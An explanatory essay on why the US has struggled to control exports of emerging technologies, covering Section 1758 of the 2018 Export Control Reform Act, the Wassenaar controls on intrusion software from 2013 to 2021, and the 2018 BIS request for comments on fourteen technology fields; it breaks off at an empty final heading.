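# Why controlling emerging technologies before they mature has proven so hard

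## How export controls work and what Congress asked for in 2018

An export control requires a government licence before certain goods, software or knowledge can go to a foreign country or a foreign person. States control exports of weapons and of dual-use items, which have both civilian and military uses. For example, a machine tool that cuts turbine blades for airliners can also cut them for fighter jets. In the United States, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) writes and enforces the dual-use rules.

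For decades BIS dealt mostly with items whose military value officials already understood. In Section 1758 of the Export Control Reform Act, passed in August 2018, Congress ordered the executive branch to identify "emerging and foundational technologies" essential to national security and control their export. This was harder because some of those technologies were still in development. Eight years later the government has published no general list of them, and BIS has issued only a small number of narrow controls.

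### The list, the entry and the licence

BIS keeps the Commerce Control List of dual-use items that may need a licence. Each entry has a five-character Export Control Classification Number, or ECCN. Entry 5A002, for example, covers encryption equipment. The 5 stands for telecommunications and information security, the A for equipment, and the last three digits identify the entry. The entry applies to equipment with a symmetric encryption key longer than 56 bits, a threshold an engineer can quickly check against a data sheet.

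A D as the second character marks software, and an E marks technology, which in export controls means the information needed to develop, produce or use an item. The E entries matter most for a field still in development, because there may be no product to control yet.

Each entry on the control list gives the reasons for the control, such as national security or the spread of nuclear weapons. The exporter checks those reasons against a chart of countries to see whether a shipment needs a licence. If it does, the exporter applies to BIS, which consults the Defense, State and Energy Departments. In *Modernizing Export Controls* (2018), the transcript of a House Committee on Foreign Affairs hearing that March, Representative Eliot Engel put the previous year's total at about 34,000 licences. Unlisted items usually need no licence, but *AI Export Controls* (Cremean, 2025) explains that BIS can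 still restrict a sale because of who the buyer is or what the buyer plans to do. The State Department keeps a separate list for weapons.

If a laboratory in California shows controlled technology to an engineer who is a Chinese national, BIS treats the release as an export to China, called a deemed export, and requires the same licence. Mario Mancuso, who ran BIS under President George W. Bush, told the House hearing that for some emerging technologies the transfer now happens inside the United States. He thought the law already covered such cases but doubted that BIS had the resources or the practice to police them.

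BIS does not control information that is public, such as a journal article or a published patent. It also does not control fundamental research, which means research in science, engineering or mathematics whose results the researchers intend to publish and on which they have accepted no secrecy restrictions. A university group can therefore work on a basic problem with foreign students without a licence, and once it publishes a method, BIS can no longer control that method. Much early work on new technologies is done this way.

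### Unilateral and multilateral controls

An export control is unilateral when one country imposes it alone and multilateral when a group of supplier countries agrees to impose it together. Governments seek agreement because of foreign availability, which means that buyers can get a comparable item from a country that does not control it. In that case, the home producer loses a sale under a unilateral rule, but the rule barely affects the buyer. Congress took the same view in 2018, when it put a statement of policy into the U.S. Code that describes multilateral controls as the most effective kind.

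During the Cold War the main supplier group was CoCom, which the United States and its allies set up in 1949 to keep dual-use technology from the Soviet bloc and China, as *How Dual Use Puts Research Under the Microscope* recounts in Issues in Science and Technology. The Wassenaar Arrangement succeeded it in 1996 and covers conventional arms and dual-use goods. The Australia Group, formed in 1985, covers materials and equipment for chemical and biological weapons. Two more groups cover missiles and nuclear items.

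Members of these groups decide by consensus what belongs on a common list, and each government then writes the changes into its own law. The groups themselves do not issue licences. Russia is a member of Wassenaar, so it can block proposals there. The process is also slow. The Bureau of Industry and Security's rule *Wassenaar Arrangement 2011 Plenary Agreements Implementation* (2012) was still adding changes from the previous year's meeting to the Commerce Control List in July 2012.

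### Collingridge's dilemma

In 1980 the British scholar David Collingridge argued that in a technology's early stages, when control is possible, people know too little about its harms to justify controlling it. By the time the harms are plain, he wrote, "control has become costly and slow" (quoted in Genus and Stirling, *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*, 2018).

While a technology is still in the laboratory, export control officials have to guess whether it will matter to a weapon, which weapon, and at what level of performance. Jones (2021), in *Trading Emerging Technologies*, reviewed earlier attempts to control technologies whose military use was still unclear and concluded that they had largely failed. In one of his cases, 3D printing, proposals to control the printers failed in the missile group in 2014 and in the nuclear group in 2016. Wassenaar members did agree to control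 one type, the machines that print gas turbine blades, once they could tie it to a familiar danger. They mainly wanted to stop buyers from using these machines in place of production equipment already on the list.

Late export controls are difficult for a somewhat different reason than the one Collingridge gave. The law review article *Social Control of Technological Risks* restates his argument that a mature technology is hard to control because firms and users have come to depend on it and resist change. Exporters resist too, but the larger obstacle is that the knowledge has already spread abroad. A government can tighten the rules on a factory at home, but it cannot take back a manufacturing method that engineers in another country have learned.

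Controlling exports of a technology early also makes it difficult to follow Collingridge's advice to keep options open and prefer decisions that can be corrected later. *Updating the Wassenaar Debate Once Again* (2019) urges care when amending a multilateral control list because members find amendments hard to reverse. Early entries are also likely to need correction. In *Advice to the US Dept of Commerce*, researchers at Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) pointed out that an early control will probably describe a kind of technology rather than a measured parameter, since nobody yet knows which parameter matters. They recommended that every such control carry an expiry date.

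### Two earlier attempts

The US government had tried twice before 2018 to look ahead systematically. The first attempt began with a task force of the Defense Science Board, a panel that advises the Pentagon. J. Fred Bucy of Texas Instruments chaired the task force, which drew heavily on industry for its members and subcommittees; Gordon Moore of Intel sat on the semiconductor subcommittee. The Defense Science Board's *An Analysis of Export Control of U.S. Technology* (1976), usually called the Bucy report, covered airframes, jet engines, instruments and solid-state devices. All four subcommittees concluded that a country's military strength came from design and manufacturing know-how, "the detail of how to do things". A rival learned little about current methods from buying a finished product, but nearly everything from buying a turnkey factory with training. The task force therefore wanted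 tight control of know-how and of the key machines that complete a production line, and looser control of most products. It considered the controls urgent because releasing know-how is irreversible.

In the Export Administration Act of 1979, Congress told the Defense Department to turn this idea into a list. The department published the first Militarily Critical Technologies List in 1980, which was meant to inform the Commerce Control List. Working groups of experts from government, industry and universities wrote data sheets giving the values at which each technology became critical, and the list grew to more than 500 data sheets. A companion list tracked technologies still in development.

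Neither list did its job. *Defense Technologies* (2006), an audit by the Government Accountability Office, which investigates spending for Congress, found that nine of the main list's twenty sections had not been updated since 1996. Of the 19 reviewers of updates whom the auditors interviewed, eight said that they or their offices lacked the expertise, and five never commented, which the programme's managers counted as agreement after 30 days. The working groups did not share a definition of "militarily critical" either. One chairman supplied his own, and others left it to each member's judgement. The Air Force had told its staff in 1996 not to use the main list. Many defence offices had never heard of the companion list, which was closer in purpose to what Congress would order in 2018.

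The Pentagon responded by doubling the budget to $4 million and setting a two-year update cycle. In 2011 it cut the budget to about $1.5 million and stopped the updates, according to GAO's *Protecting Defense Technologies* (2013). Officials who reviewed export licences told GAO they relied on their own networks of experts, whose knowledge was more current. Two years later GAO was still waiting for the department to decide whether to revive or replace the list. The defence act that contains Section 1758 also ordered the department to draw up a new list of critical technologies, according to GAO's *DOD Critical Technologies* (2021).

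Foresight was only part of the problem. The Bucy task force had a good idea of what to protect, and the first list appeared within four years of its report. But the Pentagon could not keep up the expert work of revising hundreds of technical thresholds year after year, for a document that licensing officials could do their work without.

The second attempt was much smaller. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revisions to the Export Administration Regulations* (2012) created a series of temporary entry numbers, 0Y521, for items that deserved control but fitted no existing entry. The Y is replaced by a letter for the type of item. According to the law firm ArentFox Schiff's *BIS Publishes Final Regulation Creating 0Y521 ECCNs*, A marks hardware, B test equipment, C materials, D software and E know-how, so a new piece of hardware would become 0A521. BIS could use a number for anything that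 gave the United States a significant military or intelligence advantage, or for any foreign policy reason. It then had to try to persuade allies to adopt the same control within three years.

The design addresses part of Collingridge's problem, because a provisional control lets officials act on incomplete knowledge. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) used such controls sparingly. In one case it put certain biosensor systems, with their software and technology, under the new numbers and required a licence for every destination except Canada. The numbers still exist, and BIS used them again in 2020 for software that analyses satellite images. But they only help once someone has noticed an item, and they did not require anyone to look for one.

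### Why Congress wrote Section 1758

That duty came out of a debate about China. At the March 2018 hearing, the committee's chairman, Ed Royce, said that Beijing was pressing American firms to hand over technology as a condition of selling in China, and that gaps in the rules could let through know-how in fields such as artificial intelligence and robotics. The rules also had a weak legal basis. The 1979 act had expired in 2001, and presidents had since used emergency powers to keep the regulations in force.

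A rival bill would have dealt with the problem through the Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS), a group of government departments that reviews foreign purchases of American businesses for security risks. As introduced, the bill would also have let CFIUS review deals that send American technology abroad, such as a foreign joint venture in which an American company shares its technology. Akin Gump's *The Export Control Reform Act and Possible New Controls* (2018), a law firm's guide for clients, explains that Congress dropped the idea because it would have caught many harmless ventures but missed the same technology when a company sold it, since CFIUS reviews investments, not sales.

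Kevin Wolf, a partner at that firm who had run export licensing policy at BIS under President Obama, told the House committee that the government had two options. It could take broad powers and decide case by case which deals were dangerous, or it could do "the hard work up front" by identifying the threats and writing narrow controls on them. Wolf preferred narrow controls, which would leave investors with less uncertainty, but said they would need more money, more staff and "a lot of very clever thinking". Congress chose narrow controls. This spared business a wide and vague review, but it made the system depend on identifying threats early, when, as Collingridge's dilemma holds, the least is known about a technology.

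### What Section 1758 requires

The U.S. Code first requires the President to set up a "regular, ongoing" process in which the Commerce, Defense, Energy and State Departments and other agencies identify emerging and foundational technologies. A technology qualifies only if it is essential to national security and existing controls do not cover it. The agencies must draw on public and classified information, on what CFIUS learns from its cases, and on an advisory committee whose members look five and ten years ahead.

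Before they control anything, the agencies must take three matters into account:

- the development of the technology in foreign countries;
- the effect that a control may have on its development in the United States;
- how effective a control would be in limiting its spread to foreign countries.

Lawyers call these factors tests, though the statute sets no threshold for passing them. BIS may control a technology that foreign firms also make, as long as it has considered that fact. Akin Gump still advised companies to treat foreign availability as important and to document it. A comment would help if it named the foreign company and attached its brochure, but not if it said only that the product was widely available abroad.

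Suppose an American laboratory invents a new sensor material. In the first year no foreign firm makes it, so a control could work, but nobody can show that the material is essential to national security, and a licence rule might drive away the investors and foreign researchers the project needs. Eight years later, radar makers depend on the material and the security case is easy to make. But firms in Japan and Germany now sell it too, so the questions about foreign development and effectiveness both count against a control. The statute does not specify how to weigh these questions against the security case. The best time to act is somewhere between these two points, and officials have to recognise it as it happens.

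The process must also include public notice and a comment period. Companies often know things about foreign competitors and technical limits that the government does not, and a badly worded entry can cover products that nobody meant to control.

Once the agencies have identified a technology, the Commerce Department "shall establish appropriate controls". It can choose how strict to make them, but it must at least require a licence for exports to any country under a US embargo, including an arms embargo. Those countries include China, Russia and Iran. The department can act quickly through interim controls, for instance by informing a particular company that it now needs a licence. It may not use the section to restrict the books, films and other informational materials that an older emergency-powers law protects. It does not have to require licences when a company sells a finished product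 that it generally offers to its customers, or contributes to an industry standard. These exceptions show that Congress, like Bucy, cared more about controlling the ability to make things than the things themselves.

The State Department must then propose each technology to the relevant supplier group. If the group has not added it within three years of the proposal, the responsible agency head may determine whether national security justifies keeping the control unilaterally. Akin Gump told its clients that the government "must decide" at that point, but the word in the statute is "may". Nothing in the section ends a control after three years, so a unilateral control can continue even if every ally has rejected it.

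Jones points out that a technology controlled under Section 1758 automatically becomes a "critical technology" in the investment law that Congress passed alongside it. A foreign investor who wants a stake in a company that makes the technology may then have to report the deal to CFIUS, even if the company has never exported anything. For a start-up that depends on foreign capital, this may matter more than the export licence. The Commerce Department must report on its progress to CFIUS and Congress at least every 180 days.

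Congress did not define "emerging" or "foundational". Readers generally take a foundational technology to be one that is already in production and that other important technologies depend on, but the statute does not include that definition. When Akin Gump tried in September 2018 to tell clients what might be controlled, it could only list fields mentioned during the debate, including artificial intelligence, gene editing, fuel cells and "intelligent mobile terminals". The phrase "essential to the national security" formally limits which technologies qualify. But Jones suspected that the real aim of US policy had become a monopoly on certain technologies for economic advantage, and an agency with that aim would control very different technologies from one trying to keep weapons out of dangerous hands.

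There was an argument for leaving "emerging" undefined. Wolf had defended the lack of a definition of national security in the CFIUS statute, arguing that threats change, and a fixed definition of "emerging" would also have become outdated. But without one, BIS had to decide what it was looking for before it could control anything, and the Pentagon's working groups had never managed to do that with "militarily critical".

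## The control on intrusion software, 2013 to 2021

In December 2013, the members of the Wassenaar Arrangement agreed to control software for breaking into computers. They defined the software by what it does, because no key length or other measurement separates a dangerous program of this kind from a harmless one. Wolf (2016), in *Statement of Kevin J. Wolf*, told Congress while he was still at BIS that no supplier group had previously tried to control offensive hacking tools. BIS began trying to bring this early control into US law in 2015 and was still trying when Congress passed Section 1758 in August 2018.

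### Spyware sales to repressive governments

The Arab uprisings of 2011 showed how repressive governments used Western surveillance software against dissidents, as Hinck recounts in *Wassenaar Export Controls on Surveillance Tools* (2018). Human rights groups sued a French company over equipment it had supplied to Libya, which activists said had helped the government torture its opponents. In Britain, the charity Privacy International pressed the government to stop sales of software that intercepts e-mail, instant messages and webcam images. The Washington Tariff & Trade Letter (2013) traced the Wassenaar proposal to European members that had discovered their companies had supplied Muammar Gaddafi with covert internet monitoring systems.

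Human rights and security both motivated the control. Omanovic (2013) writes in *International agreement reached controlling export of mass and intrusive surveillance technology* that the British proposal was aimed at "Advanced Persistent Threat Software". Network defenders use "advanced persistent threat" to mean skilled intruders who stay hidden for a long time. Wassenaar exists to protect international security and stability, and its members justified the control on those grounds. Wolf said the members had in mind the commercial hacking software of Hacking Team in Italy, Gamma's FinFisher in Germany and Vupen in France.

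The members also added an entry for systems that monitor internet traffic across a whole network. It covered only products that perform every function it listed, and it caused far less trouble than the entries on hacking tools.

### What the 2013 definition covered

A program had to meet two conditions to count as "intrusion software". First, its makers must have specially designed or modified it to avoid detection by monitoring tools, such as antivirus programs and firewalls, or to defeat protective countermeasures, such as sandboxing, which runs a program in isolation from the rest of the device.

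Second, the program had to extract or change data on a computer or phone, or alter "the standard execution path" of another program to make that program carry out instructions from outside. For example, an attacker who finds a flaw in a document reader can craft a document that makes the reader run the attacker's code instead of its makers' code. Programmers call code that uses a flaw in this way an exploit. The definition left out debuggers, copy-protection software and programs that owners install to track lost devices.

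One Wassenaar entry controlled systems, equipment and software specially designed to generate, operate, deliver or communicate with intrusion software. A second controlled the technology, or know-how, for developing intrusion software. The members did not control intrusion software itself because, Wolf explained, anyone with an infected phone might then have become an exporter by forwarding an e-mail. The controls therefore covered the console used to operate spyware and unpublished explanations of how the spyware worked, but not the spyware on a victim's phone.

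The definition did not mention whether the owner of the computer had agreed to the intrusion.

### The US proposal of May 2015

BIS normally puts Wassenaar changes straight into a final rule. Wolf testified that while his staff were drafting this rule, they began to suspect that the know-how entry reached much further than BIS and its advisers had understood. BIS therefore took the unprecedented step of publishing the rule as a proposal and asking for comments.

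The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Wassenaar Arrangement 2013 Plenary Agreements Implementation* (2015) would have required a licence for every destination except Canada. BIS stated that the software entry covered penetration-testing products, which security staff use to find a network's weak points by attacking it, and read the know-how entry as covering "proprietary research on the vulnerabilities and exploitation of computers". It would have presumed against a licence for any item with rootkit capabilities, which hide an intruder's presence, or zero-day capabilities, which exploit flaws that the software's maker does not yet know about. Many testing products contain encryption, and companies already exported them under an exception for encryption items. The products would have lost that exception, though BIS expected to make up for this by issuing broad licences.

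The House Oversight Committee counted 264 comments, and Wolf said they were "virtually all of them negative". They came from security companies such as Symantec and FireEye, from Rapid7 (2015), which makes penetration-testing tools, and from independent researchers. The Semiconductor Industry Association (2015) asked BIS to exclude software that companies use for defence, and noted that bills then before Congress already used the term "defensive measure".

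Some of the critics agreed with the aim. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, acknowledged that authoritarian governments relied on American and European technology but urged BIS to wait until Wassenaar had repaired the definition (EFF, 2015). Privacy International, a charity that had campaigned for controls on spyware, warned in *US Publishes Proposed Rules Implementing 2013 Wassenaar Agreements* (2015) that the American text lacked strong protection for security research.

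### Why defenders objected

A bank may hire a security firm to attack the bank's own network. The firm's code has to evade the antivirus software, run on the bank's machines and copy out files to prove that a thief could do the same. Like spyware, this code meets every part of the definition, so the product that builds and directs it falls under the control even though the bank has agreed to the attack.

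The know-how entry caused a worse problem, because defenders in different countries constantly exchange information about new flaws. Iain Mulholland, a senior security engineer at the software company VMware, gave an example at a hearing of the U.S. House of Representatives in January 2016. A researcher in Poland, whose parent company was in the Netherlands, had found a flaw in VMware's software. VMware's response team was in the United States and Canada, and the engineers who would write the fix were in India.

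Mulholland counted one licence from Poland to the Netherlands, one from each of those countries to the United States, one from the United States to Canada, and several more inside VMware's American offices, where the rule on deemed exports applied to foreign colleagues. His count was rough, since the US proposal exempted Canada and he left out the engineers in India, who would have needed a licence on the same reasoning. But each licence could take weeks or months, while attackers might already be using the flaw. He expected small research firms to stop reporting flaws, or flaws to end up on the underground market.

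Exempting sample exploits while controlling explanations of how they worked would not have helped much either. One commenter quoted in the Christian Science Monitor's *The security industry files formal objections to Wassenaar proposal* called the distinction futile because a skilled reader can work out the technique from the code.

Symantec's Cheri McGuire told the hearing that her company, which then needed fewer than a dozen licences, would need at least 1,000 new ones. The estimate was preliminary and Symantec had an interest in the outcome, but officials accepted the substance of the complaint. Ann Ganzer, who led the US delegation to Wassenaar, said the negotiators had meant to control "purpose-built suites" of software that an operator uses without the system owner's knowledge. She called many of the industry's comments "right on the mark".

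BIS had consulted industry before 2013 by showing the original idea to its volunteer advisory committees, which raised no objection. McGuire said that no cybersecurity company sat on those committees, as far as Symantec knew, and that Wassenaar adopted different wording from what the committees had seen.

### Two ways to repair it

One option was for the United States to write its own exceptions. Van Diepen (2016) defended this for the State Department in *Statement of Vann H. Van Diepen*. He said that most other members had applied the control for over a year "without apparent controversy", and that each government had wide discretion over licensing because the control was on the least sensitive part of the Wassenaar list. Hinck's account partly supports him, because BIS had made the control stricter by withdrawing existing exemptions for commercial software and offering none for research.

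The companies wanted to renegotiate the text at Wassenaar because an American exception would not help a researcher in Poland, who would still need a Polish licence to report a flaw. Mulholland thought the lack of trouble in other member countries proved little, because their security industries were much smaller. Microsoft's Cristin Flynn Goodwin said 81 per cent of the world's security companies were American. The control was also causing some trouble elsewhere, as Symantec was holding back a product while its lawyers worked out how one country applied it.

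The US government eventually did both. Wiggin and Dana's *United States to Renegotiate Controls on Intrusion Software* reports that more than a hundred members of Congress had written to the White House against the proposal. In March 2016 the Commerce Secretary, Penny Pritzker, announced that the United States would try to have the controls removed. Any change needed the consent of all 41 members. At the December 2016 meeting they turned down the main American requests but agreed to a small change of wording. The control now covered platforms for the "command and control" of intrusion software, instead of platforms for operating or communicating with it. This helped makers of clean-up tools, which have to interact with malicious code to remove it. Representative Jim Langevin, who had led the campaign in Congress, called the changes "simply insufficient" in his office's *Langevin Statement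 on Wassenaar Arrangement Plenary Session*.

A year later the members agreed to further exemptions. One covers know-how exchanged for "vulnerability disclosure", which means reporting a flaw to those responsible for fixing it, or analysing it with them, so that it can be fixed. Another covers know-how exchanged for "cyber incident response", which means exchanging necessary information about an attack with those responsible for dealing with it. A company that sells an exploit to an intelligence agency cannot use either exemption, because the agency's role is not to repair the flaw. The members also excluded software that only delivers updates with the permission of the system's owner.

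Katie Moussouris, a security researcher who advised the US delegation, described the exemptions as an "end-use decontrol" in CyberScoop's *The Wassenaar Arrangement's latest language is making security researchers very happy*. She said arms control officials dislike such exemptions because they think they are too easy to get around. The Americans persuaded them with detailed technical examples of exchanges that no licensing office could keep up with. Most of the work went into definitions, since governments did not agree on whether "technology" included source code.

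The 2013 definition of intrusion software did not change. A testing product that a company sells to a bank is neither a disclosure nor a response to an attack, so the exemptions did not cover it. Symantec's Bill Wright told CyberScoop that the basic problem was still the breadth of the definition.

### The US rule of October 2021

BIS took almost four more years to act on the new text. The Federal Register's *Information Security Controls* (2021) adopted the Wassenaar entries and added a licence exception called Authorized Cybersecurity Exports (ACE). Under ACE, exporters can ship without applying for a licence if they meet conditions that depend on the destination, the user and the purpose. For a penetration-testing tool, the conditions are roughly as follows.

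| Who receives the tool | Licence needed? |
|---|---|
| A company or government agency in Germany | No |
| A private bank, insurer or hospital in China | No |
| Another private company in China | Yes, except for vulnerability disclosure or incident response |
| A government body in China | Yes |
| Anyone in Iran or North Korea | Yes |
| Anyone, if the exporter has reason to know that the tool will be used on a system without its owner's permission | Yes |

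The condition in the last row supplies what the 2013 definition lacked by relying on what the exporter knows about the buyer, which inspecting the software could not reveal. BIS also changed how it classifies testing products that contain encryption. The 2015 proposal would have placed them under the new entries while keeping the encryption reviews. The 2021 rule instead places products with certain controlled encryption functions under the older encryption entries.

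BIS expected the whole rule to produce about 170 new licence applications a year, far fewer than Symantec had predicted in 2016 for itself alone. The estimate is weak for the new entries on hacking tools, which account for only 50 of the 170, because BIS had no trade data for them and extrapolated from total exports of telecommunications, computer and information services. BIS put the yearly paperwork cost at $2,520 by counting half an hour for each form, whereas McGuire had testified that Symantec needed an average of six months to prepare an application.

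The rule took effect on 7 March 2022 (Mohawk Global, *Interim Rule for New Cybersecurity Export Controls Delayed to March*, 2022), more than eight years after the Wassenaar agreement. BIS adjusted ACE again in May 2022 in response to comments (KPMG, *U.S. final rule, information security controls of cybersecurity items*, 2022).

### The effect on the spyware trade

The three companies that Wolf named were all European, so their own governments decided whether they could export. Goodwin told the House hearing that Italy had licensed Hacking Team. Intruders published the company's e-mails, which revealed sales to Ethiopia and Sudan. The European Union did not add intrusion software to its control list until 2015, so some of those sales probably came before the control.

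Later licences are harder to excuse, because EU governments continued to license surveillance technology for authorities with long records of abusing it (Human Rights Watch, 2026). In 2022, for example, Bulgaria approved exports of intrusion software, interception systems or both to Azerbaijan. Under the Wassenaar Arrangement, each exporting government decides on its own licences, so a member that wants a sale can approve it.

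EU governments received 320 applications for cyber-surveillance exports in 2024, according to the Italian newspaper Il Sole 24 Ore. Only 18 were for intrusion software, while 233 were for systems that intercept telecommunications. These figures don't measure how many sales the control prevented, because a company that expects a refusal may never apply. In 2021 the EU added a wider rule that requires exporters to seek approval for any surveillance item they know is likely to be used in human rights violations, even if it is not on a control list. Authorities have made limited use of this rule, according to SIPRI, a peace research institute in Stockholm.

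Defenders of the control never expected it to end the trade. Privacy International, in a statement republished in 2013 by the free-expression network IFEX, cautiously welcomed the new entries as a foundation but conceded that they did not cover everything they could. Van Diepen made the usual case for multilateral controls and added that the United States could not expect others to honour their Wassenaar commitments if it ignored its own. The control also creates a record. Human Rights Watch could trace Bulgaria's decision because an exporter had needed a licence.

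At the House hearing, Mulholland held up a sheet of paper with the code for Heartbleed, a flaw in encryption software. The code was 40 lines long, and he could have photocopied it or e-mailed it anywhere. This is a strong argument against controlling exploits and the knowledge behind them, and the 2017 exemptions partly reflect it. The argument is weaker against controlling a product like Hacking Team's, which a known company sells to a government customer under contract.

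Goodwin preferred using existing cybercrime laws to prosecute people who misuse such tools. That can work against criminals, but the customers in Libya, Ethiopia and Sudan were governments spying on their own citizens, and the courts there were unlikely to try them for it.

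## The 2018 request for comments on fourteen fields of technology

Three months after Congress passed Section 1758, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) asked the public to help it work out what counted as an emerging technology. Its *Review of Controls for Certain Emerging Technologies* (2018), published on 19 November, was an advance notice of proposed rulemaking, which an American agency issues to gather information before it drafts a rule. BIS expected the answers to lead to proposals for new entries on the control list.

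### The notice

BIS named 14 broad categories. Some were whole sciences or industries: biotechnology, robotics, microprocessors, advanced materials and artificial intelligence (AI). Brain-computer interfaces, 3D printing, quantum information and sensing, and hypersonics (flight at more than five times the speed of sound) were narrower. The remaining five were navigation and timing, advanced computing, data analytics, logistics and surveillance.

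Under these headings BIS listed 45 numbered examples, from flight control algorithms to "functional textiles". AI had eleven, more than any other category. They were neural networks and deep learning, genetic computation, reinforcement learning, computer vision (recognising what is in an image), expert systems (programs that imitate a specialist's decisions), speech and audio processing, natural language processing, planning, audio and video manipulation such as deepfakes, AI cloud technologies, and AI chipsets. BIS added two or three words of explanation to a few, such as "scheduling, game playing" for planning.

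Companies could already export most of this technology freely, except to embargoed countries, state sponsors of terrorism, and restricted users and uses. BIS wanted to find specific technologies within the categories rather than control whole categories, and it excluded fundamental research. But Akin Gump's *Commerce Gives Industry 30 Days to Provide Comments Regarding Possible Export Controls* (2018) warned clients that they would get only the list, since BIS had neither defined its terms nor explained what danger it saw in the technologies.

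BIS asked seven questions:

- how to define an emerging technology;
- what criteria would pick out the specific technologies that mattered to national security;
- which sources would help to identify them;
- which other categories deserved review;
- how far each technology had developed in the United States and abroad;
- how controls would affect American technological leadership;
- whether there was any other approach, including what stage of development should bring a technology under review.

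Under the notice's broad wording, a technology might qualify because it had potential uses in weapons, intelligence or terrorism, or because it "could" give the United States a qualitative military or intelligence advantage. BIS used the statute's word "essential" in parts of the notice but asked about technologies "important" to national security, a much lower standard.

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) first allowed 30 days for comments, until 19 December. Akin Gump objected that BIS had allowed 60 days on far simpler matters, such as possible controls on spraying and fogging systems. This time the answers had to come from engineers and researchers, who seldom dealt with export rules and were busy finishing the year's work. The Association of American Universities' *Associations Seek Extension of Comment Period for Proposed Export Controls Rule* records that university groups also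 asked for more time. On 14 December BIS moved the deadline to 10 January 2019, which extended the comment period to 52 days.

### Who answered

Lichtenbaum, a former Commerce official, and Ban and Johnson, his colleagues at the law firm Covington & Burling, counted more than 230 public comments in *Defining “Emerging Technologies”*. Most of the comments expressed concern that broad rules would hamper innovation, according to the mechanical engineers' society ASME in *Department of Commerce’s Proposed Export Controls Deemed a Hazard to Innovation* (2019).

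Nearly all the commenters named below stood to lose from new controls, or represented people who did. The Internet Association (2019) listed Amazon, Facebook, Google and Microsoft among its members, and all four also filed their own comments. The number of comments therefore overstates the number of independent opinions.

The definitions they proposed also drew on a common source. On the day of the notice, Akin Gump, where Wolf was a partner, published a sample definition of "emerging technologies". On 10 January the Semiconductor Industry Association (2019), which represents American chipmakers, filed a stricter version of it. The Council on Governmental Relations (2019) and four other university associations filed almost the same text that day. Engine (2019), which lobbies for start-ups, had already reused a long phrase from the law firm's draft.

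The Defense, State and Energy Departments had the best evidence for controls, but they did not need to submit comments because they sat on the body that would choose the technologies. The public record is therefore lopsided against controls, whether or not the commenters were right.

The format also kept BIS from combining the government's knowledge of threats with companies' knowledge of their own technology. The government could not publish its classified assessments, and the Semiconductor Industry Association complained that its members had to guess at the threats without the government's security expertise. BIS published every comment, so a company's frank answer would have informed competitors and perhaps foreign governments. Some of the association's members were unwilling to answer certain questions for that reason. The association asked BIS for a way to file confidential comments,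 as did Qualcomm and Applied Materials, a maker of chipmaking equipment.

### Fields that were decades old

Many commenters objected that the categories were broad and that the technologies in them were not new. The Center for Data Innovation (2018), a think tank, pointed out that companies had used expert systems since at least the 1980s and that work on natural language processing began in the 1950s. It wanted BIS to leave AI out altogether. The Center for Democracy & Technology (2019), a digital rights group, added that the first commercial robot dated from 1956, and it compared controls on openly available AI to controls on electricity. Amazon told BIS that five of the fourteen categories were "ubiquitous", and Genentech said much the same of biotechnology. *Export Control Comments Urge Caution* (Cassella, 2019) quoted a similar complaint from BSA, the software industry's lobby.

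The request's examples are a good argument against controlling a whole category. A rule on "systems-on-chip", listed under microprocessors, could catch any chip that combines a processor with memory and connections. The Semiconductor Industry Association noted that such chips had been on sale worldwide for decades. It also could not comment on another example, "stacked memory on chip", because the phrase had no standard meaning in the industry.

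An old field can still contain emerging technologies. The Center for Data Innovation conceded that natural language processing was seeing new advances but said it should not count as emerging. Just under four years later, OpenAI released ChatGPT. BIS had asked which specific parts of these fields were new and dangerous, but most commenters addressed whether the fields as a whole were. Many had practical reasons. The Internet Association, for example, said it could not comment on specific technologies in the time allowed.

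The Center for Democracy & Technology also reminded BIS of the trouble over intrusion software. It argued that controls change the behaviour of law-abiding firms but not of people who break the law, so BIS had to define them precisely enough to avoid restricting research and innovation. This was hard to do for technologies whose main uses nobody yet knew.

### Suppliers in other countries

To show how widely available the technologies were abroad, the Semiconductor Industry Association attached a list of foreign developers. The list included nine established makers of AI chips, of which five were in China (among them Huawei and the surveillance-camera company Hikvision), two in Britain and two in Japan. The Center for Democracy & Technology cited the Chinese company DJI, which dominated the world drone market and had combined computer vision, sensors and flight control in products that anyone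 could buy.

The chip list is long, but it consists of company names and web links, with no comparison of performance. The association described the AI chips as mostly for "inference", which means running a finished AI model. Training a new one usually demands more powerful chips. The list had only one quantum computing firm, D-Wave of Canada. The list is good evidence that foreign companies worked in these fields, but BIS would also have needed to know whether they were level with the American leaders.

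The association cited commercial satellites as a historical example. After an apparent export violation in the late 1990s, Congress made all commercial satellite technology, however harmless, subject to the same strict rules as weapons. Firms in allied countries built competing products free of those rules. According to the association, American makers lost much of their world market share partly for this reason, and the Defense and State Departments later supported looser controls. The case is a warning about treating a whole industry alike, but it is weaker evidence about a narrow control on one new technique. The association also reported that some customers were already designing American chips out of their products, in part because they feared new controls, but it gave no names or figures.

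### Foreign researchers in American laboratories

Several commenters warned that the rule on deemed exports would make it harder for American employers to attract and keep foreign talent. Matheny (2019), writing as director of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), noted that more than half of Silicon Valley's technology workers were immigrants, including many of the world's leading AI researchers. If controls limited what they could work on or discuss, fewer would come and some would leave for firms in competing countries.

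Physicists made the same point about the much smaller quantum workforce. *Research Stakeholders Urge Caution in Creating Export Controls for 'Emerging Technologies'* (Schwarber 2019) quotes a joint comment by the American Physical Society, the Optical Society and others, which called the pool of quantum researchers "very limited and highly international". The groups thought most quantum technology was too immature to control. They considered quantum sensors an exception, but thought existing rules were adequate for them.

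The Semiconductor Industry Association raised the case of a foreign engineer in California who invents a technique that BIS then controls. The engineer may then need a licence to keep possessing their own invention. The association asked whether companies would have to take such knowledge back from staff, destroy it or return it to the United States, and doubted that any of these was practical. It wanted an exemption for regular full-time employees. Google and the Internet Association asked for similar relief, which the Internet Association wanted to extend to foreign subsidiaries.

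An exemption that wide would also have covered the channel that worried Congress, Chinese students and engineers carrying knowledge home. In *Comments to the Department of Commerce, Bureau of Industry and Security*, James Lewis of the Center for Strategic and International Studies accepted that this happened, and that the Chinese government worked hard and often successfully to lure them back. He still thought the United States gained more than it lost, based partly on interviews with companies, which benefit from hiring the engineers and do not bear the harm to national security. He preferred security measures inside companies together with counter-espionage.

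The Council on Governmental Relations and its partners were pleased that BIS would leave fundamental research alone. They asked it to control only "very specific" developmental technologies, defined by measured parameters as in existing entries. Such entries would suit a university's compliance office, but writing one requires knowing which parameter matters, and in a young field that may be the main thing researchers are still trying to find out.

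### Start-ups and American platforms

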